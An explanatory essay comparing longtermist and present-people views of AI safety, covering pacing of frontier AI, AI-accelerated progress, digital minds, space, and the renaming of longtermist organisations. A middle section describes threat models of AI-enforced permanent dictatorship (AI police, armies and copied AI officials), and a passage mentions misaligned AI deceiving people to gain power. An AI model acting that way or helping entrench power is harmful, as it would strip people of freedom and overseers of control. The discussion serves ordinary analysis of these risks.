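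As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. About 14 million people die in that time, so if safe AI would have saved them all, the waits would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.17 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with older models.

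Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how fast safety research can work, which is a factual question. But how small a risk is worth waiting for also depends on whether only living people count.

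Suppose that the risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year. Someone who counts only living people should stop waiting after about five years, when the risk is 6%, while someone who holds the total view should wait another 20 years, until it is 0.7%. About 1.5 billion of the people alive in 2026 would die during those 20 years. If safe AI could have saved them, the extra wait would lose more than three times as many living people as it would save in expectation by lowering the risk.

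## 2021 to 2026: where the line falls if AI shapes the future early, and which AI work still depends on it

In his calculations about the pace of AI development, Bostrom supposes that safe AI could give people alive today another 1,400 years on average. About 93% of the people who gained such long lives would still be alive a hundred years later, which is when Greaves and MacAskill suggested in 2021 that the far future begins. Their threshold separates the interests of living people from those of later generations only if lifespans stay about the same. A hundred years also seems distant because a century usually brings a great deal of change, but AI might bring as much change in ten years.

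One could instead start the far future when the last person now alive dies, when the world enters a persistent state, or when a certain amount of change has happened. Greaves and MacAskill's "entrenchment" scenario, an AI-backed dictatorship, shows how each choice would work. An AI police force prevents rebellions, and an AI army leaves the dictator with no generals who could stage a coup. The AI system that succeeds him shares his goals, because engineers wrote them into it or because it learned them from what he said and did. He might also have his brain scanned and run as a computer program. Suppose he takes over in 2035 and the regime lasts a million years, doing the same amount of harm every year. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to fund work to prevent it can then ask how much of the harm lies in the far future under each definition.

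### A fixed date or a generation

With a fixed threshold of 100 years, the far future begins in 2126. The regime's first 91 years fall in the near future and the other 999,909 in the far future. This threshold is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on a forecast or on what anyone does. But nothing about the regime changes in 2126, so a woman born under it in 2100 lives the same life before and after that date.

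Drawing the line at the death of the last person now alive would at least separate people who exist from people who don't exist yet. The oldest person on record lived to 122, so a baby born in 2026 might live until about 2148, and the line would fall only about 20 years later than the fixed one. But if people had only a 0.07% chance of dying each year, half of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive after about 970 years, and the last would probably die more than 30,000 years from now. Everyone born under the regime in the meantime would count as a near-future person. And if the dictator has his brain scanned, and the program that runs afterwards is still him, then someone alive in 2026 is alive for the whole million years, so the far future never begins.

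Long lives also change what the fixed date means. Suppose everyone alive now can expect to live 1,400 more years. About 1,300 of those years come after 2126, so the far-future part of the benefit is about 13 times the near-future part. A presentist, who counts only people alive now, could then accept that the best options do much more good after *t* than before it, which is half of what strong longtermism claims about value, while giving no weight to future generations.

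### A century of progress in a decade

A fixed date looks even stranger if history speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies could run grows about 25-fold. That number grows so fast because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

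According to the EA Forum summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect very fast progress if companies stopped adding computing power, if efficiency improved more slowly, and if AI did not speed up its own development. Their argument has two weak points. First, more research effort does not always produce more progress, since many researchers have to wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Second, the argument applies only once AI can replace human researchers, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be.

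They illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also suggest imagining the last century at its usual pace but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, because human thought and political timetables would not speed up with the technology.

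This suggests measuring the distance to the far future in change instead of years. Tarsney's reason for having a boundary also supports this, because he places it where people can no longer model the effects of particular actions. Suppose the far future begins after as much technological change as a century used to bring. If progress continues at its usual pace until 2035 and then runs ten times as fast, nine years' worth of change happens by 2035 and the other 91 years' worth takes about nine more years, so the far future begins in 2044. If the acceleration starts in 2058 instead, close to the expert panel's central date for AGI, the far future begins around 2065. Both dates are more than 60 years before 2126.

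Nobody has a unit for the amount of change, and different fields would reach the line at different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics to speed up more than particle physics, and courts and parliaments might hardly speed up at all. The dictatorship causes a worse problem, because a very cautious regime could stop technological progress altogether to avoid situations that its founding values don't cover. If it did so in 2035, the world would have gone through only nine of the hundred years' worth of change and would never reach the line, so the whole million years of dictatorship would count as the near future.

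### Entry into a lasting state

The far future could instead begin when the world enters a persistent state, which in this case is 2035. All the regime's harm then falls in the far future, including the harm to a 30-year-old whom the police arrest in 2036. Someone who cared only about people now alive would have to agree that far-future effects matter enormously, so the claim would no longer distinguish longtermists from anyone else. Where the line falls also depends on the decision it is supposed to help with. If the preventive work succeeds, no dictatorship begins in 2035, and the far future starts at some other date or not at all. A donor comparing the two outcomes would have to sort the benefits using a different line for each.

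This boundary also assumes that a regime could last that long. Past rulers who wanted permanence didn't get it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make lasting institutions technically possible, by which they mean institutions that pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three steps:

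1. **Keeping the goals.** A written constitution records only a little of what its founders thought. A regime could instead store whole AI minds that understand the founders' wishes and ask them about situations nobody foresaw. It could keep many copies in different places and correct any copy that differed from the rest, so that errors would be very unlikely to build up even over billions of years.
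2. **Acting on them.** Human officials want other things, such as status and safety, and they age and die. Engineers could test AI officials in thousands of simulated situations. When a hard question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy in its original state, or let many copies vote.
3. **Defending them.** A regime with no military or economic rival could use loyal AI to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons, founding a competing power or escaping into space.

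They are least certain about the second step, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and even a well-designed system might change its values as it learns. They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for a few million years, because a regime willing to stagnate would have little to learn. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

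Leaders' deaths may matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. Rebellion and invasion also end regimes, so a long-lived dictator would still need the AI army to stay in power.

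They argue that all this is possible but say little about how likely it is. They allow that hardly anyone might choose to build an institution that they could not later change. But they also point out that a ruler could begin with a few decades of stability and add more later, so permanence would not need a single decision. In that case lock-in might have no sharp date, which is another difficulty with using it as a boundary.

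MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by roughly a third this century. This means he expects about a third of the present uncertainty about how well the future will go to be settled by 2100. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or AI taking power from people, such as institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he isn't very confident that these things will happen. Karnofsky's case for calling this the most important century also relies on lock-in. He named it as one of the weakest points of that case, and described his treatment of it as "pretty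 hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

The table puts the four kinds of boundary side by side for a decision made in 2026.

| The far future begins | Date | Share of the regime's harm that lies in the far future |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years after the decision | 2126 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years after the decision | 3026 | 99.9% |
| When the last person now alive dies, if lives stay as long as today | about 2148 | 99.99% |
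| When the last person now alive dies, if they live 1,400 more years on average | about 34,000 | 97% |
| When the world enters a persistent state | 2035 | 100% |
| After a century's worth of change, if progress speeds up tenfold in 2035 | 2044 | over 99.99% |
| After a century's worth of change, if the regime stops all change in 2035 | never | 0% |

A fixed date still works best for comparing two options, because the other three lines depend on what people do about AI. But if AI extends lives or speeds up history, "after 2126" will no longer mean "after everyone now alive has died" or "when the world is too different to predict". A writer who means one of those would do better to say it directly.

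### What remains of AI work without the far future

If someone keeps the line at 2126 and ignores everything beyond it, preventing extinction loses about 99.99% of its value, on the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives. The remaining value is the lives of everyone on Earth and everyone born in the next hundred years. That is enough for research on preventing misaligned AI from killing everyone, which depends on the far future less than any other AI work, to pass a government's cost-benefit test and, under some assumptions, to be more cost-effective than bednets.

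Preventing a dictatorship also keeps much of its value if only people now alive count, because they would be its first victims. If the 2035 regime made everyone's life half as good as it would otherwise be, it would be about half as bad as extinction for people now alive. On the total view it would also be about half as bad, if it lasted as long and had as many people as a free future would have. So the two outlooks may rank dictatorship and extinction similarly.

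A dictatorship that falls in 2135 and one that lasts a million years do nearly the same harm before 2126, although the second lasts 10,000 times as long. Someone who ignores what happens after 2126 therefore has almost no reason to fund work that would only make bad rule temporary. One proposal in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is to make commitments explicitly temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that this might be necessary because countries could use AI to enforce treaties indefinitely, even if both sides come to regret them. A treaty that expires after 30 years would give people alive today a chance to reconsider, but one that expires after 200 years would help only later generations.

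Success in alignment (making AI do what its designers intend) could make a lasting dictatorship easier. Finnveden and his co-authors treat reliable AI as a requirement for a stable regime, so a discovery that lowers the risk of extinction might also give a dictator loyal AI officials. In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill said he thought a large share of the future's expected value was lost in scenarios where alignment is solved but bad values are locked in. To reduce this risk, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and the manufacture of key chip components across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. People with no interest in the far future could support both measures, because they also make a coup harder in the near term.

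**Digital minds.** The case for caring about the welfare of conscious AI systems, if there are any, depends less on the far future than on which beings count morally. If a million AI systems as capable as people were running in 2035, and their number grew 25-fold a year, there would be more than 15 billion by 2038. Nobody knows whether they would have experiences that matter. If they did, any suffering would occur well within the next hundred years, but a presentist would ignore it because none of them exists today. Someone who counts all near-future beings would have a very strong reason to care.

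MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want companions that seem to have feelings, and companies to want systems that don't claim any. Owners may also design AI systems to work as hard as possible, much as farmers have bred chickens to grow quickly. The law would face questions with no precedent, such as how to count the votes of a being that can copy itself. Giving AI systems rights could help misaligned ones gain power, but it could also give them less reason to deceive people by letting them pursue their goals openly. Rules made early might last a long time, so the far future matters here. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates of 10^36 future lives if humanity spreads across the Milky Way without digital minds and 10^45 with them, in which case almost everyone who ever lived would be digital.

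**Space.** Whether rules about space matter to living people depends on how far away the resources are. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so far more energy is available elsewhere in the Solar System. A country that built an industry there first might come to dominate all the others without going to war, possibly within the lifetimes of people alive today. Rules to prevent this can be justified without appealing to later generations.

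Of all the AI-related work in the 2025 proposals, deciding who gets the distant galaxies would lose the most importance if people ignored the far future. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching a one-kilogram probe at each of ten billion reachable galaxies, at 99% of the speed of light, would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. They think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, so the first division might last indefinitely. But at about 100 billion stars per galaxy, each person now alive could have more than 100 billion stars, and it is hard to see what anyone would do with that many. Someone on Earth who lived another 1,400 years would die before receiving any signal a probe sent from more than 700 light years away.

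### Surviving and flourishing

Much of this work aims to improve the future if humanity survives. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls it work on Flourishing and contrasts it with work on Surviving. Let *S* be the chance that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe that leaves the future worth roughly nothing, and let *F* be the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best future people could feasibly reach. Raising *S* to 100% would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, and raising *F* to 100% would add *S* × (1 − *F*). In MacAskill's illustration, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the first change would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future and the second would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

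| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from flourishing divided by gain from surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The last column compares complete solutions, but funders can only buy partial progress. In the top row, a billion dollars that solves 1% of the survival problem does as much good as a billion that solves about 0.03% of the flourishing problem. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

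The low figure for *F* depends heavily on the far future. MacAskill thinks a pleasant and prosperous world might still be only a small fraction as good as the best possible one, but someone alive today might get most of what she could want from such a world. If the default future gave living people 90% of the best lives they could have, the same formulas with an 80% chance of survival would put the survival problem at 18% and the flourishing problem at 8%. Survival would then matter more than twice as much as flourishing, instead of one thirty-sixth as much. MacAskill says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. He also expects most people to neglect flourishing, because both their own interests and their moral views make them care more about avoiding disaster.

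He gives another reason to think the gap is larger than the formulas suggest. A world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or badly led, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Preventing the disaster is therefore worth less than an average surviving world. This matters more to longtermists than to people who count only those alive now, because the main gain for those alive now is that they don't die.

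MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-perfect future is hard to reach partly because its value may be a product of many factors, so doing badly on one greatly reduces the total. Twenty factors that are each 90% as good as possible leave about 12% of the possible value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model has implausible implications. With hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one (about 440 factors at 90% would give that result), and work on flourishing would be astronomically more important than work on survival, however little it achieved. Since nobody can count the factors, this is better evidence against relying on the model than for its conclusion.

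The same critic objects that the factors range only from zero to one, although some futures would be worse than nothing, such as a dictatorship under which most people would rather not have been born. MacAskill accepts that preventing vast amounts of suffering might be the top priority on some values, but his series concentrates on making good futures better. Including negative futures would probably strengthen the case for work on the quality of the future. It would weaken the case for work on survival, because some of the futures that work makes possible would be bad.

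Effective altruists have repeatedly debated whether to put survival or improving the future first. The EA Forum, their main discussion site, held an Existential Choices Debate Week on the question in March 2025, and MacAskill took part in a symposium on its opening day. His essays appeared that August. In April 2026 the site devoted another week to the subject. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, introduced the week as a choice between avoiding near-term catastrophes and improving "the futures where we survive".

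### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much of this a longtermist has to accept depends on the kind of longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the usual argument, with its examples of AI, pandemics and nuclear war, supports only a modest conclusion, which they call minimal longtermism. It is the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes further in three respects:

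- People can greatly improve the far future in many different ways, and reducing existential risk is only the clearest.
- Far-future effects largely determine which option is best in nearly all the decisions that nearly everyone makes.
- Both claims would probably stay true for decades even if the world spent more than half its income on the far future.

AI work adds a few items to the list of ways to improve the future. Preventing a permanent dictatorship already falls under minimal longtermism if the dictatorship would be about as bad as extinction, because Greaves and Tarsney count such outcomes as existential risks. Work on digital welfare, how to divide up the stars, and the difference between a good future and the best one goes beyond minimal longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney were very uncertain about efforts to improve values and institutions. They saw no clear way to make improvements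 last, whereas extinction is plainly permanent, and huge numbers of people have already tried for thousands of years. AGI could make improvements last if Finnveden and his co-authors are right. It also opens up less crowded work, since few people have worked on the rights of digital minds. But estimates of what such work achieves still rest on personal judgement.

Early lock-in would also remove slow methods from the list, because they would have little time to work if AI settles much of the future in the 2030s. Greaves and Tarsney discuss better education, which might produce wiser voters, and patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money for much later use. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will be 14 in 2035. A fund that earns 5% a year grows 130-fold in a century but only by about half in nine years. Alexander described a similar effect in 2022, writing that longtermists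 rarely work on economic growth or on changing values except for their shorter-term effects. He thought this was because they expected a technological turning point within a hundred years, which put them "on the same page as thoughtful short-termists".

AI work gives little support to the claim about nearly all decisions. A transport minister can't legally give her budget to AI safety, and someone deciding what to have for breakfast doesn't have the option of securing an arms treaty instead. Greaves and Tarsney consider two ways to extend the argument to everyday life. First, if a woman gives half of whatever is left in her bank account each month to pandemic prevention, she slightly affects the far future whenever she buys anything. Second, nearly every choice has some small influence on economic growth, education or social norms, which might each matter for a very long time. They find both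 arguments suggestive but inconclusive, because a tiny influence outweighs the pleasure of a good breakfast only if the stakes are astronomical.

The claim about resources depends on how much better existential risk work is than the alternatives. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends 0.001% of its income on this work, and that the value of each further dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If a dollar of this work now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the two become equal once spending grows tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take about 4% of world income, 400 times as much. The best split keeps that ratio, so it puts about 0.25% into reducing existential risk. If the work is now 10,000 times better, the two become equal only when spending reaches 10% of world income,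 and the best split puts about 71% into risk reduction and leaves everyone about $3,570 a year.

Where AI safety falls in that range depends largely on whether future people count. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety does about 4,000 times as much good as bednets on the restricted estimate. For someone who counts only living people, the advantage is about threefold, even if the chance of catastrophe is ten times higher, at 1%. These figures compare AI safety with bednets rather than cash for the very poor, and the returns to safety work have probably fallen since 2021. Still, the threefold advantage fits the modest budgets of minimal longtermism, and only the far future could justify the enormous ones. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that a world could sustain enormous budgets anyway, since people would burn out or rebel.

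### Has longtermism produced anything new?

Some critics argue that longtermism has produced no recommendation of its own since it was named in 2017. They ask for a proposal that is supported by good evidence, was first made by longtermists, could be carried out soon, and would not be wanted by anyone for near-term reasons. Preventing extinction by AI fails two of these tests, since Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers already included superintelligence, and people alive today have every reason to want to prevent their own extinction. Economic growth and moral progress fail for similar reasons.

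Patient philanthropy has a better claim to be longtermist, but it would be hard to sustain over long periods. A foundation that owned 0.002% of the world's wealth, and whose investments grew two percentage points a year faster than the economy, would own about 40% of the world's wealth after 500 years. Governments would probably step in long before then. Refuges, which do little for people alive today, meet the last condition, but people were building shelters long before 2017.

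A view can also meet all four conditions and be unimportant, or fail them and matter a great deal. If a view implied that governments should spend ten times as much on a familiar danger, its consequences would be new even if the danger and the remedy were old. The charge is stronger against those who presented longtermism as a reason for donors to change course, because the change then has to show up in what donors fund.

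Rules for sharing out other star systems may come closest to what the critics want. Living people have little to gain from them, and it is at least possible to start negotiating. There is some precedent, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bars states from claiming territory in space, though it was not written for self-copying probes. The evidence for such rules is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting now because countries could agree more easily before any of them can send probes. If a century of progress takes a decade, countries could gain that ability within the working lives of the diplomats who would negotiate the rules.

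## 2022 to 2026: what the longtermist name does to the case for AI safety

An engineer who tests whether an AI system follows instructions may care only about people now alive, yet others often call her work longtermist. Lizka's 2023 EA Forum post, *longtermist causes is a tricky classification*, traces the confusion to two uses of the word. Some people apply it to work whose main purpose is to influence the long-term future. Negotiating rules for distant galaxies would fit this use. Others apply it to a cluster of causes that longtermists have often recommended, such as AI safety and biosecurity, whatever the motives of the people who work on them.

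The two uses diverged as the cluster grew, because many newcomers thought AI and pandemics were urgent for reasons unrelated to distant generations. Lizka describes mistakes that can follow. A funder might ask someone to choose grants for the long-term future because he works on AI safety, even though he does that work only because he finds his project interesting. Someone who rejects longtermism might avoid AI safety, although she would support it for the sake of people alive today. Lizka wasn't sure how often this happens, but one reader who worked on pandemic preparedness replied that they had felt uncomfortable about having no settled view on longtermism because they had assumed their field was longtermist.

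Holden Karnofsky, a more prominent example, oversaw the grants that Open Philanthropy called longtermist. In an interview that Lizka quotes, he imagined his moral beliefs as a parliament in which each view holds some of the seats, and he gave only "a minority" of it to the view that the number of future people settles what matters most. He worked on AI mainly because he thought the risks "imminent and real enough" to compete with other causes even if the future counted for much less, a reason the longtermist label does not convey.

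### How the public reacts to the word

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander suggested talking to non-philosophers about existential risk instead of longtermism. MacAskill replied by citing tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the educated general public reacted about equally well to both ideas. The three most popular messages were that Covid-19 had shown the need to prepare for risks to humanity's long-term future, that your children or grandchildren may well face a serious threat, and that we should seek a good future for "the children of their children", meaning our great-great-grandchildren. Among terms for the danger itself, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk".

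None of those messages mentions AI or anything thousands of years away, so they show little about either side's proposal. One question in the tests did cover AI. It asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last. MacAskill didn't think this result told him much. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, replying to Barnes (2023) in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, said that the organisation had not designed its earlier work to compare the two approaches, and that he knew of no study designed to do so.

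Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024 that came closer. In the first, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of causes and rated a movement that would give resources to each. Half of them read a moderate description of AI work: "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The other half read a blunter one about preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction. Across causes, people generally liked the blunter descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was no apparent gap for pandemics or climate change. Rethink Priorities puts AI in neither group. The two AI descriptions differ in more than the mention of extinction, since only the moderate one refers to research and regulation.

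The second study tested the word "longtermism". Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group saw only names, such as "existential risk reduction", another only descriptions, and the third both. The description of longtermism was close to MacAskill's definition, but added that the long-term future might be "hundreds or thousands of years away". Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Most of the other names were more popular when shown with a description, but longtermism wasn't. People also picked it as their least favourite more often than any other item, and as their favourite less often.

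In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal").

| Item | Average rating | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The average for longtermism is still on the positive side of the scale's midpoint of 4. But participants were also least interested in learning more about it, and most interested in catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. In 2022, MacAskill had said that many people, especially on Twitter, hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a worry for "tech bros" or doomsday cultists. The British results suggest that this attitude was not typical of the public two years later, at least when the cause is called AI safety.

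But he was right that people are bad at guessing which messages will do well. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on its findings, and four were wrong. For example, traders gave a 72% chance that the British public would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

The studies can't show whether the word harms AI safety, because participants rated longtermism and AI safety as separate items and nobody read an argument for AI safety with the word attached. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to give two random groups the same account of AI safety, call it longtermist for only one group, and compare how many people in each group support it. Each participant also rated several items, which invites comparison, whereas people outside a study would usually meet one at a time.

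It is also unclear what people disliked. The description of longtermism they read presented an abstract moral view, while the description of catastrophic risk reduction listed dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. They may have disliked the abstraction, the distance in time, or the "-ism". Someone unenthusiastic about the description might still like the 2022 message about great-great-grandchildren. And liking an idea on a seven-point scale is very different from giving money or changing careers.

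### Organisations that changed their names

Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for tests of this kind. But Open Philanthropy had stopped using the name before the 2024 results came out. By the autumn of 2023, it was hiring for a Global Catastrophic Risks team "formerly known as the Longtermism team" and had renamed the group that recruits people to the field, previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes that group's aim as increasing the number of people who work to prevent catastrophes, especially those that could endanger billions.

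Tom Barnes listed these and similar changes in November 2023 and guessed that the reason was almost entirely bad publicity. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy replied that publicity wasn't most of her reason. She had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022 and published it a year later. She thought people who did this kind of recruiting were often worried about AI or other catastrophes, but kept using terms that described their concerns less well because they had started with them. She added that she favoured "global catastrophic risks" much more strongly as she came to expect advanced AI sooner. In her 2023 post, she had also objected that "longtermism" suggests sustainability and far-off problems, which is misleading if the danger is close.

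Zabel spoke for herself, so her reply doesn't establish why the whole organisation made the change. It does show that shorter timelines persuaded at least one senior person there that the old name no longer fitted. In an older announcement, Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for no longer calling its global health and animal welfare grants "near-termist". It said the word gave the false impression that those grants reflected no concern for future generations.

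Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also renamed this area of its work from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Michael Townsend, one of its researchers, told Barnes that the new name was meant to include donors with different motives. Some give because extinction would prevent future generations from existing, and others because a catastrophe in the next few decades would harm people alive today. A technical AI safety researcher in the same discussion said she was not a longtermist, so for people like her the wider name was accurate and did not hide a longtermist motive.

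A wider name can also leave donors knowing less about what they are paying for. Townsend said that Giving What We Can would be happy to recommend projects that only make sense to longtermists. The Longtermism Fund, which the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy runs, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. But according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, it still supports work to safeguard humanity's long-term future. A donor who cares only about living people could reasonably give to a fund with the new name and end up paying for something she thinks is of little value. (Longview has since decided to close the fund, as Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports.)

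In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* argues that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks are significant, and that few people have worked on reducing them. These reasons don't depend on the far future, so a longtermist and someone who counts only living people could both accept them.

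The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, closed in August 2026 because its managers had other work they thought more valuable and because grants to individuals and companies created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they retired the name because the fund's reputation rested on their judgement, and a new team should earn its own reputation. They didn't object to the word "long-term". The fund's remit was "broadly longtermist", but it had mostly financed work on AI risk for several years. EA Funds launched its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day, and the new name reflects that focus.

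Naming a programme after a danger can also mislead people. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had thought the organisation opposed AI development in general. It still expected most of its spending to go towards preventing catastrophes, but it wanted room to fund work on AI's greatest potential benefits.

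### Critics who attack AI safety as longtermist

Some critics use the name to argue against AI safety itself. The Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) soon after the EU agreed on its AI Act. The commentary describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future should be policymakers' absolute priority, and places extinction by a malevolent superintelligence "in the very far future". Cotra's 2020 report had given a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. CEPS may have thought that forecast wrong, but it criticises longtermists for worrying about a distant event when many of them expected it within decades, which is the misunderstanding Zabel feared.

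CEPS also objects that longtermists give future benefits the same weight as present ones. Governments normally discount them, partly because a later benefit may never arrive. Longtermists do allow for that possibility, since Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of future population account for the chance that humanity won't last. They don't discount well-being merely because it comes later, and someone who thinks they should can fairly reject their conclusions. But the objection has little force against a case that counts only living people. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test, the kind CEPS recommends, at a 7% discount rate if the catastrophe is ten years away.

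The complaint that longtermists have only one priority, the survival of the species, also loses its force. CEPS says they overlook pandemics, climate change, education and jobs. Longtermists have always counted pandemics among their concerns, and Shulman and Thornley give almost all of their budget to pandemics. More importantly, once the calculation leaves out benefits to later generations, AI safety has limited value, and other uses of money can do more good.

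CEPS's remaining objection is that stopping AI development could deprive people of benefits such as better medicine. This loss matters more if only living people count, because many of them would die during a long delay.

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for the accountable use of AI, made a more detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. This is the strong version. MacAskill prefers the weaker claim that people should do much more to protect future generations. Loi and colleagues call it a "valid moral claim" that future individuals matter, so they may be closer to MacAskill's view than their title suggests.

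Some critics accuse longtermists of false precision. They argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present concern. Counting only living people removes the almost infinite number. But the critics also object that the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. This objection weakens the case based on living people more than the longtermist one, because lowering the figure to 0.1% can be enough to make bednets the better choice.

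Another complaint is that longtermists treat AGI as inevitable, so the public debate is about how to control it rather than whether to build it. Some people who work on AI safety do talk like this, but neither moral view requires it. Someone who thinks AGI is half as likely as others do should put half as much value on preparing for it. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development also assume that governments and companies have a choice.

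AlgorithmWatch also argues that such sums leave out dignity and rights, because no amount of benefit can make up for violating them. This objection applies equally to sums that count people alive today. But people who think in terms of rights may have their own reason to support AI safety. A company that exposes everyone on Earth to even a small risk of death without asking them arguably wrongs them, however many people might live later.

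The dispute about money doesn't depend on longtermism either. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety research, and argue that attention to extinction draws resources from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms. Because those harms also fall on living people, someone who counts only living people can't dismiss them as trivial beside the future, but she can still think the chance of extinction is high enough to deserve more money. At the end of their paper, they write that what is at stake is not whether humanity survives an "abstract future intelligence". The case for preventing extinction by AI fails on both moral views if they are right that the danger is not serious. Even if they are wrong about that, removing the word "longtermist" won't answer their other points about rights and accountability.

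### Reasons to keep the name

Barnes worried mainly about honesty. He thought it "somewhat deceptive" to change the name for publicity if the motives behind the work stayed the same. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, but talks only about the danger to people alive today, leaves out her main reason.

The missing reason can affect which projects she supports. Suppose one project lowers by one in 1,000 the chance of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, after which humanity recovers fully. Another lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Counting only people alive today, the first is worth about 8.2 million lives and the second about 830,000, so the first is about ten times better. On the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people, the second is worth about ten billion lives, more than 1,000 times as much as the first. Both projects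 would fit a fund for "global catastrophic risks", so a donor who can't find out whether its managers are longtermists can't tell which one they would choose.

One commenter on Barnes's post thought that the earlier advice to talk about extinction was worse than the change of name. He argued that telling people AI might kill them and everyone they know is misleading if the speaker takes seriously only disasters that leave almost nobody alive. This is a fair criticism of a speaker with that view, but not of Nanda, who gave the advice and cares more about people alive now than about people in the distant future.

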